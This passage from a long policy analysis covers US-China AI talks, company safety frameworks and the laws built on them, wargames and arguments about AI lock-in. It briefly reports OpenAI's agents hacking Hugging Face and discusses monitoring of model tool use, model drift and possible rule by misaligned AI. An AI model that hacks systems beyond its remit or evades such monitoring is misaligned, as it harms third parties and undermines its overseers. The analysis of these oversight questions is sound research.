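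The Chinese record is even vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, but a future Chinese government could deny that he did without contradicting anything China has published.

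The older commitment, made in Lima, is firmer on paper because it names one decision and both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would presumably cover nuclear weapons too, since using them is a major military action. But if officials came to treat it as a replacement for the Lima commitment, the rule on nuclear weapons would become weaker.

### Preparation or coincidence

The earlier talks might have prepared the way for the later ones. This is more plausible on the Chinese side, because Xi took part in both. He had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons, so a broader version would have been a smaller step in 2026. The change of leaders that makes this relationship a useful test happened only in Washington.

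The failure of the Geneva talks may also have been instructive. Singer cites it in arguing for a narrower conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. Six months later, Bessent announced an exchange of testing practices. But testing was an obvious subject after Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, so Bessent could have chosen it without considering Geneva.

Unofficial dialogues could also have kept ideas alive while the officials were not meeting. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019, with some of the same experts taking part over the years. When the new official talks were announced in May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that helps run the unofficial dialogue, compared them with the talks of 2024. In September Sun told Lim and Kok that an alert system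 would need designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Soon afterwards Yuyuan Tantian, which had interviewed a central participant in unofficial talks, listed classification and reporting procedures as goals for November.

This shows that experts and Chinese state media had similar ideas at about the same time, but not who influenced whom. Sun may have already known the government's position, and almost any alert system would need a list of what to report. There is also no public evidence that experts carried the Lima sentence itself into the 2026 talks. Experts kept working on the dialogue after the leaders had agreed on the channel. In October, Brookings held a discussion on practical steps for it, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

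Most of the other evidence suggests that the two sets of talks had separate origins. In 2024 the State Department and the National Security Council led for the United States and the foreign ministry led for China. In 2026 the Treasury secretary and a vice premier in charge of trade led instead. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. That description is true and compatible with an earlier dialogue elsewhere, but it does not present the new talks as a continuation of those in Geneva.

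The shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that the 2026 understanding borrowed from the 2024 statement. China had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a year before Lima, so Xi's words in 2026 could come from that initiative. The idea is also general enough that two governments worried about autonomous weapons would probably reach it independently. Neither text contains an unusual definition or arbitrary threshold that would suggest borrowing.

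The timing fits the selection account of Downs and colleagues well. Talks lapsed under a new American administration that had little interest in AI safety, and resumed when Mythos gave it a reason to worry about cyberattacks. The two governments would probably have started talking in 2026 even if Geneva and Lima had never happened. Lima may have made the Shenzhen understanding a little easier for Xi to accept, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

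### Chip restrictions in the same month

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covered computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, was also responsible for the dialogue.

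The leaders met as planned even though a China Daily editorial had accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports. This suggests that the talks can continue despite the dispute over export restrictions, which took up much of China's attention in Geneva, though it is easy to keep talking when neither side has to give anything up. Bessent told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on human involvement. He also argued that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As long as Washington holds that view, it is unlikely to offer China the chips it wants in return for safety commitments, and Singer thinks it should refuse any such trade.

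In May, Sun suggested that the two governments discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Instead, Bessent and He now deal with AI incidents alongside tariffs and rare earths. This gives the AI talks senior attention and a regular forum, but it also lets either government delay them to gain an advantage on trade.

What each side hopes to learn creates a further difficulty. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking helps the United States understand China's progress and its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was arguing for dialogue, but learning about the other side's vulnerabilities is also the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. A Chinese official who heard the remark would have a good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers. Singer proposes limiting what the two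 sides share, for example by leaving out their methods for extracting sensitive information from models. These limits would make an exchange safer, but each side would also learn less about whether the other's tests work.

### Commitments nobody can check

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. Monitoring seems very hard to do. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether an officer made a decision or just clicked to confirm the software's output. Inspectors would need to examine the command system, which neither military would allow. Even then, they would learn only how the system worked that day, because a software update could later remove the human step.

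A notification channel is easier to judge, at least after an incident. If a Chinese or American model caused a serious incident that later became public, each government would know whether the other had warned it. Repeated failures to warn would damage trust in the channel. But governments may learn of incidents late, because private companies run most of the models. Lim and Kok quote the Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani, who asks whether the two sides would use the channel effectively, and they note that companies have no part in it. Requiring American and Chinese companies to report incidents to their own governments could therefore matter as much as the channel itself.

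The record of earlier hotlines is poor. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and high-level military contacts resumed only after the 2023 summit. China may stop answering when a crisis begins, which is when the channel would be most useful. The September summit also produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but a memorandum cannot force either side to answer.

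### What could survive a change of leaders

The wording of the principle of human involvement is likely to last, because it is easy to repeat and few leaders would want to say the opposite. For the same reason, a new president repeating it in 2029 would be little evidence that it constrains anyone. It would be much stronger evidence if both militaries wrote a published definition of "involved" into their own procedures, because a later government would have to change those procedures to escape it.

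The incident channel has the best chance of lasting influence, provided that officials add specifics such as a list of reportable incidents, named contacts and regular test messages. These would create the habits that Pierson's theory relies on. A wider agreement could also adopt the channel's definitions, but the channel has no specific ones yet.

Exchanges on testing seem more fragile. They depend on specialists who trust each other, and an accusation of technology theft could end them quickly. But a testing method that both countries adopt can remain in use without further meetings. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be deeper than any they have reached so far, because it would require companies in both countries to change what they do.

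The dialogue is closely tied to He, Bessent and the trade truce. The two governments extended the truce by only two months, from 10 November 2026 to January 2027, when the dialogue will face its first test. If the truce collapses and the AI talks continue, that will show that the talks are somewhat independent of trade. Trump and Xi also plan to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

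The channel will face a harder test when Bessent leaves office, at the latest when Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the next administration appoints someone to run the channel and works from the same list of incidents, the content will have outlasted the people who negotiated it. If it announces another "first" dialogue, the two countries will have repeated what happened between 2024 and 2026. A serious AI incident could happen before then, and the public may learn only years later whether anyone used the channel.

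## Company commitments and the laws that followed

Private companies build the leading AI models, so agreements between governments matter only as far as those companies follow them. Since 2023, the companies have also made their own promises, which are easy to abandon. Even so, one idea from company policies appeared in European and Californian rules within two years.

### The White House commitments of 2023

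In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They undertook to:

- test their models for dangers such as help with weapons
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
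- label AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society
- work on major problems such as climate change.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence through the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies met them. Two researchers each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

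A low score may reflect silence more than inaction, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some high scores are misleading too. Labelling averaged 92 percent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. Protection of model weights did worst, at 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

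The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the September group scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did in its ordinary business. This is the selection account of Downs and colleagues, applied to companies. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies do that anyway to attract customers. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed their behavior.

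The companies' commitments formally remained in place after the Biden administration ended. The government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not revoke the commitments, perhaps because they did not require the government to do anything.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them and what it would do if it could not. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies chose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate".

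By late 2025 only twelve of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had not, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The difference appears to be IBM and Samsung, which the first paper does not list as either having or lacking a framework. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, compared with three of the nine others. None of those three was Chinese, although three Chinese companies had signed.

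Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100 percent if its treatment was exemplary. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

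These scores measure how far AI companies are from mature industries, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. For instance, the Seoul commitments did not require a chief risk officer. But some gaps do fall short of the commitments. Under the commitments, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", yet all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in a way outsiders could check.

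The frameworks are also only promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow them. In one case that outsiders could check, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although its framework had promised to share results.

### How the safety framework became law

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on all three.

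The Seoul summit's contribution was therefore to spread an existing idea. Nine more companies published frameworks after the first three. Some would probably have done so anyway, but the most likely reason smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver did is that they had publicly promised to by a deadline.

The EU's AI Act then created legal duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with a duty to adopt a framework. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

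| | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company, with outside advice | The company, which must justify them | The company, though the law defines catastrophic risk |
| When safeguards fall short | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Do not develop or deploy, "in the extreme" | Add safeguards and reassess; decide whether to proceed by the company's own criteria | No duty to stop |
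| Changes to the framework | Company decides | Explain publicly | Record what changed and why | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days |
| Legal force | None | None | A way to comply with the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

All four texts share nearly the same basic design, in which the company writes its own thresholds and links them to safeguards. The rule on stopping changed most. The EU Code keeps a version of it, but signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable by criteria they specify themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant commitment. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company could release a model that had crossed one of its thresholds if its framework allowed this.

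Both sets of rules also added provisions that Seoul lacked. EU signatories must estimate when they will have a model that passes their next risk tier. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also may not make false statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

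California's law contains unusually direct evidence of the origin of its central rule. The legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. A wish to regulate AI doesn't by itself explain why California chose frameworks over, say, a licence. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy helped to inform California's law, the EU Code and New York's RAISE Act. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the texts support the claim.

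They are less clear evidence that Seoul played a role. In its findings, the legislature credits the companies and does not mention any international agreement. SB 53 does take some of its wording from the OECD, including its definition of an AI model as a system that can "infer" how to generate outputs.

This is a case of layering, because the new rules left the voluntary policies in place. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed in May 2026 with one for SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI says its older voluntary policy still governs practices that go beyond the law. The weakness of this arrangement is that if California can fine a company for breaking its compliance framework, the company has a reason to keep its firmest promises in its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

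### Thresholds that moved

Companies have loosened their voluntary policies several times, usually citing competitors. In October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, Anthropic widened its emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. However, OpenAI also said it had set stronger requirements for safeguards.

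xAI's changes are harder to defend. Between February and August 2025 it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft, including cyber thresholds that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker commitments.

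Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026, when it stopped promising to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Its stated reasons were that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

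*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research organisation, compares Anthropic's old and new policies. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it turned a stricter security standard, meant to stop theft by governments, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also merged two thresholds for AI that does AI research into one higher threshold. The old policy would have required Anthropic to show how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, though it mostly assesses its own work. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. That is a fair point, but it also suggests that the original promise was worth less than many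 people believed.

The change also suggests that Anthropic did not rely on its main rivals to keep the promises they made in Seoul. All of them had promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not control, so Anthropic would not be alone in its restraint if they kept that promise. But an Anthropic executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Seoul commitments created no body to check on signatories, so each company had little reason to trust the others. They also let companies revise their approach if they explained why in public. Anthropic did so, which let it drop the substance of a commitment while still following the agreed procedure.

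The best evidence that a threshold can still restrain a company comes from OpenAI. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered.

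The threshold was only one reason OpenAI tightened security. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, which would have forced the company to do so under any policy. But OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's use of software tools specifically because of the finding on 7 August. So the threshold had some effect of its own, even though OpenAI had loosened its rules on release the year before.

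### Government testing before release

Promises to let governments test models have lasted, but they have not become law in the same way. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

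Later in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the American institute examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues gave only these two of the 16 companies credit for sharing information with the government. More testing agreements followed in May 2026, and an executive order in June provided for up to 30 days of access, which was also voluntary.

The work has therefore survived a change of president and two changes of the American institute's name. But the arrangement is voluntary, so if a test finds a serious danger, the company decides whether to release the model. SB 53 also leaves that decision to the company. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to report how involved those evaluators were, but it does not give the government a right to test. Legislators may have found it easier to require frameworks than testing, because a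 state can demand a document without employing anyone who can test a model.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which news reports now list under SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

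1. Controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is strong on internal audit, which was a weakness of the earlier frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, had scored zero on it. But none of the accord's four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test.

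Unlike the 2023 commitments, this one soon had deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and Reuters gives the same date for the internal teams. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but it may be harder to learn what the auditor found.

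Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments. The form changed under the new president, but the government still asked mostly the same companies for voluntary promises.

### Whether pledges lead to law or forestall it

Defenders of voluntary pledges often present them as a first step towards law. Critics reply that pledges let governments look active without legislating. Wang and colleagues caution that pledges and laws on AI are both too recent for there to be much evidence on which works better, so both sides are arguing from a handful of cases.

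California is the best evidence for the first view, because its legislature turned an industry practice into a legal duty and said it was doing so. The EU is weaker evidence, because it was going to regulate advanced models anyway and company policies mainly helped fill in the details.

The US federal government is the critics' best example. Two presidents have collected pledges since 2023, but Congress has passed no comprehensive law on advanced AI. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, which comes close to offering it as a substitute for regulation. But he had opposed new rules before anyone signed the accord, so it may have given him a convenient argument without changing the outcome. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

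The same companies made much the same promises in all three places, but only two of the three legislated. Whether politicians already wanted a law seems to explain the difference better than the pledges do. Politicians who wanted one could base it on the pledges. That helped California to act, but it probably also limited how much the law demanded, because lawmakers started from practices that companies had written. SB 53 contains no duty to stop, which fits this explanation, although a stricter bill might simply have lacked the votes. Lawmakers could still go beyond what companies had offered, as they did with the rules on reporting incidents.

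### National rules with an international reach

Of these arrangements, only the Seoul commitments were clearly international, with signatories from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China. The two White House texts were American initiatives, and the rules that followed came from one regional bloc and one American state. The idea began at a California company, was then adopted in an international pledge, and later became law in California.

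These rules still affect people elsewhere, because companies seldom want to build a different model for each market. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter hope it will become a starting point for global standards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But neither set of rules applies to a Chinese developer that stays out of both markets, and the three Chinese signatories had not even published the frameworks they promised.

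International bodies may have more influence on how the rules change. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's technology department must also consider such standards when it recommends whether to update the law's definitions. The network of AI safety institutes could have some effect on the state's rules this way if it produces standards specific enough to use.

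## Forecasts, simulations and arguments about the coming decades

California reviews its AI definitions every year, which gives its law some chance of keeping up with the technology. International agreements are much harder to revise. Leicht argued in 2025 that agreements made before advanced AI arrives will probably fail, because governments will keep changing their minds about what AI is and why it matters.

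### Before or after a crisis

Leicht expects several of these changes of mind. Negotiators might begin with deepfakes and copyright, then find a few years later that their governments care mainly about jobs or weapons. Each change makes earlier compromises worth less. It also moves the decision from technical officials to ministers and heads of government, who have little reason to trust a deal that others made for different reasons.

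Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical regulation of a consumer market. Once AI became a prominent political issue, governments started treating the Act as economic policy with some bearing on security, and it almost failed. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, likewise finds that the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely blindsided Europeans who had worked on the subject for years.

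But the Act passed, so the example only partly supports Leicht's argument. Reopening the text also let negotiators bring in the OECD's definition of AI, so the upheaval helped one earlier arrangement. A treaty might not survive the same upheaval, because it binds only the states that accept it, while the EU can pass a law over some members' objections.

Leicht thinks events such as a major cyberattack or the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors could lead to narrow deals. His model for such a deal is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, but did not last. He also warns that leaders who negotiate in a hurry can do great harm, as they did at Versailles in 1919 after sidelining their experts.

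Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also expect rapid progress only after a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, they doubt that governments could currently control the leading companies, even if they wanted to. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone.

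The crises they studied also provide the best case for acting early:

- After the 2008 financial crisis, governments worked mainly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. They replaced the existing Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates financial oversight.
- After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments used the IAEA to negotiate binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.
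- In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response there. Few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a procedure ready.
- COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet governments mostly acted alone. The later Pandemic Agreement has no binding commitment to fair access to vaccines.

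Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. COVID-19 shows that having a body in place is not enough. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, but they say it was hampered by its lack of enforcement powers, disputes over expertise and quarrels about who was at fault. They think governments cooperate best when a crisis harms all the major powers about equally and its cause is clear. An AI incident that hurt one country and looked like another's fault would meet neither condition.

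All of these cases began with a crisis, so they cannot show that a crisis is necessary. Another of the paper's examples, the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, suggests that it isn't. American officials had a draft ready years before governments agreed on the amendment, and no sudden disaster prompted the agreement.

Neither Leicht nor Wilkinson and colleagues made a precise prediction for 2026, but their positions imply rough ones. If Leicht is right, a shock would probably lead to a narrow deal between leaders that draws little on earlier AI diplomacy. If early preparation matters more, governments would probably respond through the AI bodies and texts they already have.

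The new dialogue between the United States and China fits Leicht's account better, because it began after the Mythos announcement and the two governments used their existing trade consultations instead of a forum built for AI. The network of AI safety institutes, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider the best home for an international crisis team, spent the summer publishing advice on testing language models.

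However, 2026 was not a full test of either view. The attack on Hugging Face in July was far smaller than the disasters that Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, and the deals that followed are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last.

### Forecasts

Experts on AI diplomacy often make predictions without numbers. Leicht calls meaningful agreements before advanced AI "nearly impossible". Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is "decades away at best". The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions is neither global nor binding, so it does not refute their forecast. Without a probability or a clear test, these forecasts will be hard to judge later.

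Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check for accuracy, but they are only indirectly relevant to agreements. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the time was 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. An international body founded in 2025 might already have closed by 2045. If AGI arrives much sooner, today's arrangements will have had little time to become hard to leave.

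Advanced AI could well arrive sooner than forecasters expect, because they have tended to underestimate its progress. In a 2022 tournament, experts and professional forecasters predicted test scores and computing power. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that every forecast for 2024 and 2025 was too low. People who misjudge how fast AI advances will probably also misjudge agreements that depend on that speed.

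Some questions about agreements would suit a forecasting site, such as whether the Council of Europe's convention will be in force by 2030. The influence of early coordination is much harder to forecast, because even in 2050 people may disagree about whether the summits of the 2020s influenced a given treaty, which would leave no agreed way to score the forecasts.

### Simulated races

Role-playing games let researchers watch people negotiate over AI that does not exist yet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race between the United States, China and large technology companies. Three of its designers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually had 8 to 12 players. They came from university courses, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and other groups. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development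 or governance.

The game works as follows:

1. Players form four teams, two of them governments and two of them companies.
2. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and decides what AI research to do. It can keep its choices secret.
3. A facilitator decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Dice settle some of the results.
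4. Research moves the teams up four levels of technology. At the top is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
5. A team that deploys this AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy it and any one system is unsafe, the game ends badly.

Players seldom agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one cheated. Cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Last-minute talks usually failed too. The best endings came after players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict checks. Even then, the outcome usually depended partly on dice rolls.

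Agreements also suffered when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators almost always gave them that option.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper on unstructured versions of the game, reports that players reached agreements more easily when cooperation began early and then grew, or when they recognised a common threat. These findings give some support to both sides of the dispute over timing.

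These results are weak evidence about real states, for reasons that Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The same three people designed the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and helped to write the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. They also describe most patterns with words like "often" instead of counts. The players were mainly young, well-educated and from Europe or North America, so the finding that China behaved more consistently than the United States reflects how such people imagine China.

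The rules may also have encouraged cheating. Teams could win by gaining power, and asking players directly whether to defect suggests the idea to them. Players also knew the game would soon end, so they had little reason to fear retaliation. Real governments seldom know they are in the last round, although the prospect of a decisive lead in AI could also make them less afraid of retaliation.

The game's designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to unsettle the players, but by 2024 the game's pace had turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates. This supports the game's assumptions about technology but is little evidence that its diplomacy was realistic.

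Running many more games would not solve these problems. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) replaces human players with AI models in simulated nuclear crises between fictional states, and notes that models can play thousands of games. But its scenarios are deliberately artificial, and the models differ systematically in how they behave, so a result could depend on which model the researchers chose. Simulations are better for finding ways an agreement might fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

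### The argument that AI could make institutions permanent

Institutions have always depended on people, who change their minds, disobey and die. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove this limit, making it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill goes further and argues that events with extremely long-lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes.

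They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely. This is slightly broader than the usual meaning, because people might still be able to reverse the outcome as long as they very probably won't. The argument has four premises:

1. AGI can preserve a detailed goal without losing any of it.
2. AI systems can enforce the goal and stay loyal to it.
3. No outsider can overthrow the institution.
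4. Somebody with enough power wants to build it.

Preserving the goal is the easiest part. An AGI could learn in detail what the founders meant and, long after their deaths, answer questions such as how an old treaty applies to a new weapon. Copies would protect it from damage. If an institution keeps three copies, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of corrupting a given bit of data, the chance that most copies get that bit wrong is about 0.03 percent. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001 percent. A war or an earthquake could destroy several copies at once, so the institution would need to store them far apart.

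But international agreements seldom fail because people lose track of the original meaning. Governments often choose vague words because they disagree, and an AGI can preserve a shared intention only if the governments had one. Founders who wanted a permanent agreement would have to settle many more disputes at the start, and would probably hold out longer for good terms, as in Fearon's bargaining model.

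Enforcement is more doubtful. The AI systems would have to keep the same goal while learning about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards, such as restarting an untouched copy of the original AI for important decisions and having many copies vote, but admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. The premise also requires solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect a solution to be possible with enough time and effort, but do not claim that anyone will find it in time. If nobody does, they think the likely alternative is rule by misaligned AI, which would also end human institutions.

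MacAskill applies the idea to treaties. Two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey an agreement, and each could check the other's systems. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem, because a country that later became much stronger could not order its forces to break the deal. But each country would have to show its rival the inner workings of its most sensitive weapons, a more extreme version of the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. A country could also secretly keep some forces outside the system.

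The third premise is that no outsider can interfere. Foreign armies have ended many regimes that were meant to be permanent, including Hitler's "thousand-year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Lock-in therefore requires a world government, a dominant country or alliance, or weapons that give defenders a lasting advantage over attackers.

MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become dominant, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose, for example, that two countries' capabilities start at 1 and 0.9. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the second country will be at 90 when the first reaches 100. If each country's growth is instead proportional to the square of its capability, the second will be at only about 8.

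Nobody knows whether AI progress will follow either curve, and the second country could catch up by stealing the first one's work. Theft was very common in games of *Intelligence Rising*, and several teams often reached the top level in the same turn. Defensive weapons such as castles and trenches protected their owners only until attackers learned how to overcome them. MacAskill's main example of a permanent advantage is settling other star systems, which is unlikely to affect diplomacy before 2050.

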